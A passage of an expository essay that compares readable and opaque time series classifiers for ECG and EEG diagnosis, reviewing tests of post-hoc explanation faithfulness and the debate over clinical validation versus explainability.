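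QUANT's success does little for interpretability, even though a quantile is about as easy to understand as a median. The method feeds its quantiles to a large forest, whose trees get larger as the amount of data increases. The median tree had 275 leaves on one set of EEG recordings and 379,112 on hourly traffic counts.

A simpler network isn't necessarily readable either. Saadatmand, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification*, studied networks that carry a running summary *h* of the series and update it at each time point:

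*h*ₖ = *A* *h*ₖ₋₁ + *B* *x*ₖ.

S4D is a network that keeps many running summaries of a time series, each with its own fixed rate of fading. If a summary halves at each step, a reading that adds 8 to it contributes 4 one step later and 2 the step after that. The more complicated Mamba networks let the update depend on the input. Saadatmand and colleagues found that S4D was consistently more accurate than the Mamba networks on 59 datasets from MONSTER and the UEA archive, and needed less computation. An improved version of S4D matched or beat Transformers about ten times its size. These results are a good reason to try a smaller network first, but a doctor still couldn't follow its thousands of fading summaries.

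MONSTER is also a limited guide to high-stakes decisions. Many of its datasets contain animal sounds, satellite measurements or everyday movements, and none consists of ECGs. It keeps each person's recordings together in most of the movement and EEG data, which improves on the random splits of the UCR comparison. But in one satellite dataset, neighbouring samples are so alike that every method got a very low error. For diagnosis, a comparison of readable and opaque models on PTB-XL's 21,800 ECGs, with no patient in both the training and test data, would be more informative than any of these averages.

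### Training time

On the same type of processor, HIVE-COTE 2.0 took 264 hours to train on 142 datasets, MultiROCKET-Hydra took 80 minutes and QUANT took 13 minutes. A single dataset accounted for 66 of HIVE-COTE 2.0's hours. A few days of computing hardly matters for a hospital that trains a model once a year, but the difference matters much more when a team wants to find a mistake in its data, correct it and train again, as Rudin's group did with the manholes.

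*The Meta-Learning Gap* (2025) describes HIVE-COTE 2.0, the archive's most accurate traditional classifier, as unusable on larger real-world datasets because it trains too slowly. It is therefore missing from the comparisons that would be the hardest test of its lead over deep networks.

Readable models aren't always quick to train. A full shapelet search considers every subsequence of every training series. One ECG lead of 5,000 points contains about 12.5 million subsequences, and the search slides each one along all the other recordings. According to Middlehurst and colleagues, the time grows with the cube of the series length, so doubling the length multiplies the search time by eight. Random sampling solves most of this problem. A later version of the Shapelet Transform Classifier tries 10,000 random candidates by default and is not significantly less accurate than the full search.

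Nearest neighbour with DTW needs little or no training, but each prediction takes a lot of computation. Comparing one lead of a new ECG with all 21,800 recordings in PTB-XL would mean filling in about 545 billion grid cells, or about 100 billion if warping were limited to one second either way. Programs can skip many comparisons that cannot produce the nearest match, but the work still grows as the hospital adds patients.

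### Time per explanation

A small shapelet tree or rule list produces its explanation while computing the label, so the explanation takes no extra time. A post-hoc method needs extra computation for each explanation, and the amount varies widely between methods. TimeX++ and Dynamask are both fast enough for a doctor looking at one ECG. But at the speeds reported in *TimeSAE*, a million explanations would take TimeX++ about two hours, and could take Dynamask more than nine days.

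The speed of Integrated Gradients, which may need 300 runs of the network, depends mainly on the network's size. In a test on artificial data, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim measured 82 milliseconds per run for the small version of the foundation model MOMENT and 1,354 milliseconds for the large one. At those speeds, 300 consecutive runs would take about 25 seconds for the small model and almost seven minutes for the large one, not counting the time to compute gradients. Processing many runs together can save time, but the large version would still be a poor choice for this job because it was no more accurate than the small one in the same study.

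HIVE-COTE 2.0 is even harder to explain quickly. It provides no gradients, so a method such as SHAP must rerun the whole ensemble for every altered copy of the series.

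## Whether post-hoc explanations are faithful to the model

A heatmap can be wrong about which time points the network used, and this is hard to check because the correct answer is unknown. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, for instance by planting a pattern in the data or by deleting the highest-scoring points to see whether the prediction changes. Most of the large experiments date from 2018 to 2024, so they cover older methods such as Integrated Gradients (IG) and SHAP but not newer ones such as TIMING.

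### Planting a pattern with a known position

Several later studies use artificial series from a 2020 benchmark by Ismail, Gunady and colleagues. *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) uses ten of its datasets. Each series starts as 50 time points of generated background, such as a repeating wave or random noise. A program then adds 1 to a stretch of the series for one class and subtracts 1 for the other. The altered stretch covers either 30% or 10% of the series, and a good heatmap should highlight it.

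On one easy dataset, integrated gradients (IG) applied to a deep network had a combined precision and recall score of 0.83, compared with 0.36 for random highlighting. On the two hardest datasets, IG scored below random highlighting, with 0.24 against 0.36 on one and 0.20 against 0.21 on the other.

IG may have been faithful despite its low scores. If the network had learned little from the hard datasets, a faithful heatmap would look like noise. On one of these datasets, SHAP scored 0.65 when it explained ROCKET but 0.38 when it explained MrSEQL, which was less accurate on those data.

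Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, raise the related objection that a network may need only part of the planted stretch and may use something outside it. If the stretch has 15 points and the network relies on five of them, a perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight only those five. Its precision would be 1, but its recall would be one third and its combined score 0.5.

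They also point out that adding 1 to a stretch changes the average of the series, so a network can predict the label without learning anything about order in time. Their own artificial dataset forces the network to learn patterns over time and combine at least two channels.

### Deleting the highest-scoring points

Deletion tests also work on real data, where the correct explanation is unknown. Suppose a network gives a recording a 0.9 probability of atrial fibrillation. Replacing the 10% of points with the highest heatmap scores lowers this to 0.3, while replacing a random 10% lowers it only to 0.8. The heatmap therefore appears to highlight points that the network relies on.

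But the altered recording may look like nothing in the training data. Replacing every QRS complex with zeros, for example, produces an ECG that no living patient could have. The probability might fall because the network lost its evidence, or because it responds unpredictably to strange inputs. A poor heatmap could therefore score well just because it leads to stranger recordings.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which also deletes the highlighted points from the training series and trains a new network on the result. The new network was trained on series with gaps, but it isn't the network that the heatmap explained. For example, if the original network relied on P waves, the new one might rely on the spacing of the beats instead and be just as accurate, in which case the test would count against a correct heatmap.

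Turbé and colleagues instead train the network on series with noisy gaps before testing explanations of it. They replace a random share of the time points, up to 80%, with noise in blocks of one to seven points.

This is a clear improvement, although training matches the test only approximately, because the training noise falls at random while the test removes the most informative points together. A hospital also can't use the method on an ECG recorder it has already bought unless the supplier trained the network this way.

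### Results on electrocardiograms

Turbé and colleagues tested six attribution methods on ECGs using a convolutional network, a Transformer and a Bi-LSTM, which reads the series in both directions. Their main score is the area under a curve that plots the normalised fall in the network's output against the share of the series removed. A higher score means the method found more influential points.

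| Method | Bi-LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random scores | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

(DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity for a baseline input. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP are fast approximations of SHAP that use the network's internal calculations.)

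Most of the methods found points that mattered to the network, which is evidence for post-hoc explanation. But Kernel SHAP was no better than random scores on two of the three networks. Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same kind of quantity, was the best method on two of the three. Kernel SHAP probably tried too few altered copies for the number of time points. Its theoretical guarantees apply to exact Shapley values, so they don't help a doctor whose software produces a bad estimate.

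The best method also depends on the network. DeepSHAP ranked first on the convolutional network but second to last on the Bi-LSTM. IG did reasonably well on all three networks, and it also beat several methods designed for time series in the later test by Jang and colleagues (2025).

Even good methods were better at ranking the points by importance than at measuring how much each one contributed. A point that scores 0.1 out of a total of 1 is probably more important than one that scores 0.05, but Turbé and colleagues found that it doesn't necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. This is a problem for methods whose main claimed advantage is that their scores add up to the output.

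### A committee of classifiers as referee

Nguyen and colleagues use deletion differently in their framework, AMEE. They replace the points that an explanation highlights, using four kinds of replacement, and measure how much accuracy a committee of up to five classifiers loses. They then rescale the results so that the best explanation gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

The kind of replacement matters a lot. On one hard artificial dataset, where the ten explanations included the correct one, the test ranked it sixth with a single kind of replacement and first with all four.

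On 15 real datasets from the UCR archive, SHAP applied to ROCKET averaged 0.84, IG applied to a deep network averaged 0.56, and random highlighting averaged 0.37. Results varied widely, even among ECG datasets. IG scored 0.99 on ECG5000, where random highlighting came last with 0, but on TwoLeadECG IG scored only 0.18, below random highlighting at 0.39.

The map taken directly from MrSEQL's weights averaged only 0.31, worse than random. AMEE measures whether the highlighted points matter to the committee, so a map could be right about MrSEQL and still score badly because the other classifiers use other parts of the series. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily count against intrinsic interpretability. AMEE is useful for finding informative parts of a dataset, but for the same reason, a high score doesn't establish that a heatmap is faithful to one hospital's network.

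### A good average can hide bad explanations

A doctor needs the explanation to be right for the patient in front of her, but most tests report only averages, which can mislead. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) gives an example from an artificial dataset. Replacing the 15% of points that DeepSHAP scored highest reduced the network's output by an average of 0.66 on a normalised scale. A large fall suggests that the explanation found points the network relied on, but of the four series shown, two had a large fall and two had almost none. In the first two, the highest-scored points clustered in the burst that determined the class, while in the others they were scattered over the whole series.

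An average fall of 0.66 could mean about 0.66 for every patient, or almost 1 for two thirds of them and almost 0 for the rest. Wei and colleagues therefore also report the skewness and kurtosis of the falls. Skewness is negative when most falls are large and a few are small, and kurtosis is high when the falls cluster tightly. Neither is much use without the average. For example, Kernel SHAP had high kurtosis in one test because it failed on nearly every series.

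If the network assigns a label a very high probability, deleting even the right points may hardly change its output, so a small fall doesn't always mean that the heatmap is wrong. Wei and colleagues checked this by training a Transformer to give better-calibrated probabilities. The explanations became more consistent, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

They then tested three types of network on 20 public datasets, one of them a large ECG database. Kernel SHAP came last every time. DeepSHAP was best for convolutional networks, and Shapley value sampling was best for the other two types. On those two types, IG and several other methods worked on some datasets and failed on others. Shapley value sampling was the most reliable overall, although it is also the slowest of the six methods.

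### One method, two software packages

All these tests depend on the software computing the method correctly. Peter and colleagues checked this by running the same methods in different packages. For IG, they used TSInterpret, which relies on the Captum library, and SIGN-XAI-2, which relies on Zennit. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish right bundle branch block from healthy ECGs in PTB-XL, and it was 97% accurate. They ran both packages on this network with a baseline of zeros and 50 steps between the baseline and the recording.

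The mean rank correlation of −0.14 came from 443 test ECGs. The paper describes the test set as 10% of 3,316 recordings, which would be about 332, and doesn't explain the difference. Rank correlation is 1 when two sets of scores put the points in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. No ECG had a correlation above 0.5, so the disagreement wasn't limited to a few odd recordings.

The highest scores agreed better than this suggests. Peter and colleagues compared the top 5% of points from each package and divided the number of points in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.26, so the packages shared roughly two fifths of their top points. Random choices would have given about 0.03. Still, a cardiologist would have seen very different pictures, with only the Zennit version highlighting the M-shaped wave.

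Peter and colleagues don't identify the cause. The other four methods they compared (gradient saliency, occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution) gave identical results across packages. The problem is worrying mainly because IG is widely used and someone using only one package would have no reason to suspect it. Users can easily check the IG scores by adding them up and comparing the total with the difference between the network's outputs for the recording and the baseline. If the two clearly disagree, the scores are wrong, although a correct total wouldn't prove that each score is right.

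The tools for evaluating explanations are not much better adapted to time series. Of the 52 evaluation metrics Peter and colleagues counted in the packages they reviewed, 44 can run on time series, but only two were developed specifically for them. Both compare a heatmap with a known correct answer, which an ordinary patient's ECG doesn't have. Some of the others assume that each point matters independently of its neighbours. *XTSC-Bench* (2023) had already warned that metrics borrowed from general frameworks can mislead on time series.

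None of the 52 was designed for frequency-based explanations. A deletion test is hard to adapt to them because slightly changing one frequency can alter the signal at every time point.

### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

A heatmap of a trained network should look different from that of an untrained one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

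Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, produced nearly the same heatmap even after every weight had been randomised. Some heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network.

Randomising the model's top layers soon scrambled which points integrated gradients (IG) marked as counting for the label and which against it. But the outline of the bird was still visible in the heatmap, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation.

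This happens because IG multiplies each point's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, but the same should happen with an ECG and a baseline of zeros. If an R peak is 1.5 millivolts high and the signal between beats is 0.05 millivolts, the R peak gets 30 times the score for the same average gradient. The heatmap for a network with random weights could therefore highlight the QRS complexes, as a cardiologist would hope.

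*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the tests can establish, because their results depend on the data. On images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore still be useful on others. Passing shows only that a method depends on the network, which is a weak requirement for faithfulness.

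### What the scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that IG and SHAP scores, even when computed exactly, are unreliable for answering some questions about a network, such as whether raising a measurement slightly would raise or lower the output.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. A method is linear if, for a model that sums separate functions of each measurement, each measurement's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP have both properties.

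Two further assumptions are that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about, and that the network is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

An example with one measurement shows why this causes trouble. The measurement is 2, the baseline is 0, and there are two possible models:

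- The first model's output is 3*x*.
- The second model's output is 10*x* up to *x* = 1, and 14 − 4*x* after that.

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 6 at the actual value. Any complete method therefore gives the measurement a score of 6 in both models, even though raising the measurement to 2.5 would increase the first output to 7.5 and reduce the second to 4. A score of zero also doesn't mean that a model is insensitive to the measurement, because its output can rise and return to its baseline value while still changing steeply at the patient's reading.

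Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to networks with many inputs. Suppose someone uses an input's score to decide whether the output is rising or falling. Whatever rule they use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here specificity is the guaranteed probability of recognising a rising output, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of recognising a falling one. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

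This is a worst-case result, so IG and SHAP might still do well on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each dataset. They checked whether explanation methods could identify which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

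None of the datasets was a time series, and the image experiments looked at single pixels. A doctor is more likely to ask about a whole P wave than about one measurement. The theorem also covers groups of inputs, but the experiments are weaker evidence about groups.

The result is also consistent with the good deletion scores of IG and Shapley value sampling. Deletion replaces points with noise, which is often a large change, while the theorem concerns the model's behaviour close to the patient's own values. A method can therefore find influential points well and still be useless for predicting how a slightly taller P wave would change the model's output.

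### What remains possible

Despite the theorem, all the usual methods correctly describe a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for extremely small changes. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network repeatedly on altered inputs.

They calculate, for example, how many model runs it takes to check whether changing ten features by up to 5% ever moves the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the features, about 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The same check takes five runs for one feature and about 200 million for 20. If each measurement is a feature, 20 consecutive features cover only 40 milliseconds of one ECG lead.

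Although testing every possible change to a heartbeat is infeasible, a hospital can check whether flattening the P waves changes the label by running the classifier once more on each recording. The result is exact for the altered version tested.

### When a hospital retrains its network

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit on global rankings of features. When features are correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable when someone retrains the model, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features without ties. They checked the proof by computer.

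If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run a model that relies on the second. A faithful ranking of features by importance has to change with the model, so it can't be stable across runs. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but the average ties equivalent features and no longer describes any single model.

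The theorem doesn't show that the heatmap of a particular ECG is wrong. If a retrained network relies on a different lead, a faithful heatmap ought to change. In practice, because all twelve leads record the same heart, a network may rely on different leads after retraining. A hospital that retrains its network every year may then find that last year's list of important leads no longer applies, and it would also have to repeat any tests of its explanations.

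### Choosing and testing a method for one task

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reply that nobody needs a method that works for every network and every question. Turbé and colleagues want users to test the methods on their own task, then use the one that does best. In their example, four attribution methods produced very different heatmaps of the same ECG for a Transformer that recognises right bundle branch block. Shapley value sampling, which had the highest deletion score for that type of network, highlighted a compact region that cardiologists also use for the diagnosis.

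The heatmap also suggested that the network relied almost entirely on one lead, although cardiologists use criteria from other leads too. Such a network might fail when one electrode comes loose, and the hospital can test this by blanking out the lead.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Without a deletion test, a hospital might well choose Kernel SHAP for its good theoretical reputation. But the hospital has to test the same network and software package it uses, since changing either can change the result. The test also has to match the question, because a method that finds influential points may not predict the effect of a small change. A good average score is only moderate evidence that the next patient's explanation is faithful. It would be better to delete the highlighted region from that patient's own recording and compare the result with deleting other regions of the same size.

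People are most likely to judge a heatmap by whether it looks medically sensible, but this is poor evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a heatmap highlights the M-shaped wave in lead V1 of a patient with right bundle branch block. The network may have used that wave, or integrated gradients (IG) may have highlighted it because it is tall. Another package might have highlighted something else.

To test the heatmap, the hospital could smooth the M-shaped wave into an ordinary QRS complex and run the network again. A large fall in the predicted probability of bundle branch block would be good evidence that the wave mattered. If the probability hardly changed, the heatmap might be wrong, or the network might have detected the same fault in lead V6, so the hospital would next alter both leads together.

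## Medicine: explanation or clinical testing as the ground for trust

A hospital can smooth out the M-shaped wave and rerun its network to see whether the network relies on that wave, but this doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors use the network. Researchers who prioritize clinical testing think hospitals should spend most of their effort studying patient outcomes. In their view, a doctor can trust a classifier, as she would a drug, if it has worked in tests on patients like hers.

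### The case for testing first

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain how lithium steadies mood. But plausible explanations have sometimes badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who were given high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer, and died at a higher rate, than the comparison group.

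Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, apply this lesson to AI. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors what they want for decisions about individual patients, and that thorough testing, both where a model was developed and elsewhere, is a more direct way to get it. They also warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) gives the same warning, arguing that for black-box models such a rule would in practice mean post-hoc explanations.

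Human experts' judgments are also hard to explain, and experts often disagree. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), 124 raters sorted brain recordings into six classes, and two raters agreed on average only 52% of the time. If a program does better than that in a fair test, a hospital that rejects it because it is uninterpretable will misdiagnose some patients it could have diagnosed correctly.

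This argument requires testing that goes well beyond accuracy on held-out recordings. Researchers would have to compare the program with current practice, measure what happens to patients, and limit its use to the task they tested. *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (2026), an interview study, calls for tests of ECG programs to cover emergency departments, rare conditions, different recorders and misplaced electrodes. It also recommends counting knock-on effects such as extra investigations.

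Doctors seem fairly sympathetic to this position. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) reports interviews with 23 clinicians in England's National Health Service. They didn't trust the automated ECG readings they already had but were positive about newer AI. They valued explanations but didn't consider them essential if the system was accurate.

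### What a test can miss

In a well-known case, researchers who trained models on hospital records found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

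Defenders of testing can rightly reply that the model was correct about deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different task without a new test. But the model would have scored well on the usual test with held-back records, and someone has to suspect the problem before they can design a trial that would reveal it. In this case, the suspicion arose because one of the models consisted of written rules, including one about asthma that a doctor could read.

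Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept many of the criticisms of explanation methods but deny that clinical validation alone can keep people in control of medical AI. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings, or harder for clinician and machine to make good decisions together.

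The second worry concerns the individual patient. An excellent trial might find that a classifier is right about 95% of patients, but it doesn't identify the other 5%. A doctor who can see that the label depends on a stretch of signal from a loose electrode might catch one of those errors. Experiments can show whether doctors do catch more errors with explanations.

### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

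Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies electronic patient records to many American hospitals, sells a model that recalculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, in intensive care and on ordinary wards. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where the AUROC was 0.63. The alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. It went off in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

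Both sides can cite this result. An outside test found the problem without explaining any predictions, as Ghassemi and colleagues would expect. But the test came after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model, and results at one hospital are only a rough guide to performance at another.

The model is a logistic regression, so it is a black box mainly because Epic kept it secret. If hospitals had seen the weights, their doctors could have looked for inputs that depend on local habits, such as how readily staff order a blood test, but they couldn't have predicted the AUROC of 0.63. A hospital that buys an alarm like this needs to run it silently on its own patients first, whether or not it can see the weights.

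### A seizure score for one patient

The seizure score 2HELPS2B is both readable and well tested. Many seizures in very ill patients cause no visible movement, so doctors record the patient's EEG and use the score to decide how long to continue.

Suppose a patient had a suspected seizure on the way to hospital. Her EEG shows sharp discharges that recur once a second over one side of the brain, with faster activity on top of them. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, give the points:

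| Finding | Points available | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges that may be part of a seizure | 2 | 0 |
| Periodic discharges, or slow rhythmic waves, on one side (or periodic discharges on both sides independently) | 1 | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of these | 1 | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 | 0 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 0 |
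| Earlier seizure, or a recent suspected one | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **3** |

A score of 3 means a predicted risk of 50%. If a neurologist decides that the fast activity is only muscle noise, the score falls to 2 and the risk to 27%. She can make this correction in a few seconds without special software.

Struck and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals, five in the United States and one in Brussels. Among patients with a score of 3, 55% had a seizure during the recording. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 2.7 in the data used to develop the score. This is good for such a simple model, but the researchers worked from past medical records and treated any finding missing from a report as absent.

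Struck and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the first hour of EEG. Patients who scored 0 had a 3.1% risk of a seizure within 72 hours, so an hour was enough for them. They recommend at least 12 hours of recording for a score of 1 and at least 24 for a score of 2 or more. Our patient therefore needs at least 24 hours with or without the disputed point. The 50% figure may be too high after a single hour, because only 26.6% of patients who scored 2 or more at that stage went on to have a seizure.

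Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, tested the score in Taiwan on recordings that mostly lasted 20 to 30 minutes. Of the patients who scored 1, 12% had a seizure within 24 hours, as did all five who scored 4 or more. The 12% matches the original prediction, but partly by luck, because Hsiao and colleagues counted clinical seizures, while Struck and colleagues counted seizures on the EEG. A history of seizures was by far the most common reason for scoring a point, so the Taiwanese results are weaker evidence about the score's EEG findings.

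Testing a score for one use doesn't justify using it for another. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) examined whether the score also predicts recovery and death in critically ill patients, and does not support using it alone for that purpose.

### A network that shows a similar brain recording

Barnett, Rudin and colleagues trained a prototype network to recognise some of the EEG patterns that a neurologist must identify to use 2HELPS2B. The network sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns and "other" by comparing each recording with 45 learned examples. Fifteen of the examples fall between two classes, because many real recordings do.

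The prototype network's average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the black box whose layers it reuses. This is evidence that a readable last step need not reduce accuracy, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the prototype network receives 50 seconds of signal and the black box was designed for ten. The extra signal may account for the improvement.

Performance on seizures was also weaker than the average suggests. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds, was only 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the black box.

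At a second Boston hospital, the network's average AUROC fell to 0.85. A different and much smaller group of experts labelled those recordings, so some of the drop may be due to the labels rather than the patients. No one could have predicted the drop from the examples on the screen.

Barnett and colleagues then had eight medical workers, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classify 100 recordings with and without the network, two weeks apart. None was an EEG expert. With the network's help, their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved. Average time per recording rose from 25 to 32 seconds.

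Practice doesn't explain much of this improvement. The five people who had help in the second session gained 27 percentage points on average, and the three who had it in the first session were still 20 points better with it than without.

However, the screen showed a bar chart of the network's predictions beside the similar example, and nobody saw the chart alone. Someone who ignored the example and copied the tallest bar might have improved just as much. The researchers also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the experiment provides little evidence about ambiguous ones, where a doctor would most want help.

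Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge the usual weakness of prototypes, which is that a clinician must infer how much features such as wave height or the distance between peaks affected the classification.

### Heatmaps and matched examples for ECGs

The usual explanation for a deep ECG network like the one by Ribeiro and colleagues is a heatmap. Heatmaps can be most useful for diseases that doctors don't normally diagnose from an ECG. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) describes heatmaps for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, that highlighted mainly the stretch after the QRS complex and the T wave.

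Little evidence suggests that such heatmaps change what doctors do. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), clinicians find them "somewhat helpful", mostly as reassurance, and seldom treat a patient differently because of them. That reassurance is useful only if it depends on whether the network is right. Arends and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on ECG networks, producing more than 1.5 million heatmaps, and concluded that their reliability was limited. Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, agree and add that it is also difficult to turn an explanation into something that supports a clinical decision.

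Researchers often don't assess the quality of their models' explanations. *ECG-XPLAIM* (2025) cites a review of explainable AI in cardiology in which 43% of studies made no such assessment and only 11% involved clinicians in one.

*ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers matched examples instead. Its prototype network covers all 71 labels in PTB-XL and has three parts. One compares whole recordings to judge rhythm, one compares stretches of about a second to judge the shape of the waves, and one looks for changes that affect the entire ECG. For one patient, the network diagnosed a heart attack and showed about a second of the ECG beside a similar stretch from a known case, so that a cardiologist could compare the two directly. Both had raised segments after the QRS complex in neighbouring leads.

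Over the 71 labels, ProtoECGNet had an average AUROC of 0.913, and the best black box had 0.925. The gap was larger on the 16 rhythm labels, where the prototype part scored 0.906 and a comparable black box 0.940. On the 52 labels that depend on wave shape, the prototypes scored 0.905 and the black box 0.887. A possible explanation is that a short matched example suits a distinctive shape better than it suits an irregular rhythm. All the data came from one dataset, so it is unknown how either model would do on other data.

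Two doctors rated the prototypes from 1 to 5. The cardiologist's ratings for how typical each example was of its diagnosis averaged 4.29, and the internist's averaged 3.59. The doctors saw no patients or predictions. Sethi and colleagues left out examples that the doctors recognised as mislabelled, which probably raised the averages. But finding these examples is an advantage of prototypes, because mislabelled training cases would have stayed hidden in a black box.

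### Convincing explanations and correct ones

In *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), seven final-year medical students looked at 20 ECGs, each shown next to the example that a prototype network had matched with it. They found 67.9% of the matches convincing when the network was trained in the usual way, and 82.9% when it had first learned its examples from unlabelled ECGs. But the second network was the less accurate classifier, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.900.

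Song and colleagues used only cases that both networks had labelled correctly. This was a sensible way to compare the explanations, but it left out mislabelled cases. Those matter most for safety, because an explanation helps a doctor catch mistakes only if it is less convincing when the label is wrong.

Suppose a network labels 100 ECGs and gets 90 right, and its matches convince doctors in 83% of the correct cases. If the matches are equally convincing in the incorrect cases, doctors who reject every unconvincing label will discard about 15 correct labels and two wrong ones, and the labels they keep will still be only 90% correct. If the matches convince them in just 30% of the incorrect cases, the doctors will catch seven of the ten mistakes while still discarding about 15 correct labels. The students' ratings provide the 83% figure but don't measure how convincing the matches are in the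 incorrect cases.

### Separating the prediction from its explanation

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare doctors who see only the prediction with doctors who see the prediction and the explanation. The best recent experiments of this kind are on images, not signals:

| Participants and task | No model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
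| 35 neurosurgeons, medical images | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists, skin images | not reported here | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 457 hospital clinicians, chest x-rays, ordinary model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| The same clinicians, deliberately biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The neurosurgeons' results come from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review. Seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the heatmap raised it by another 0.8. When a heatmap led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. The review also found that doctors generally rated heatmaps well for trust and clarity, so a questionnaire would have made them seem much more useful than the accuracy figures did.

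In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised dermatologists' average accuracy by 2.8 points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. But 20 of the 76 dermatologists did worse, while 34 did better. The explanations imitated a dermatologist's reasoning, which may be why they helped more than the neurosurgeons' heatmaps, although the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

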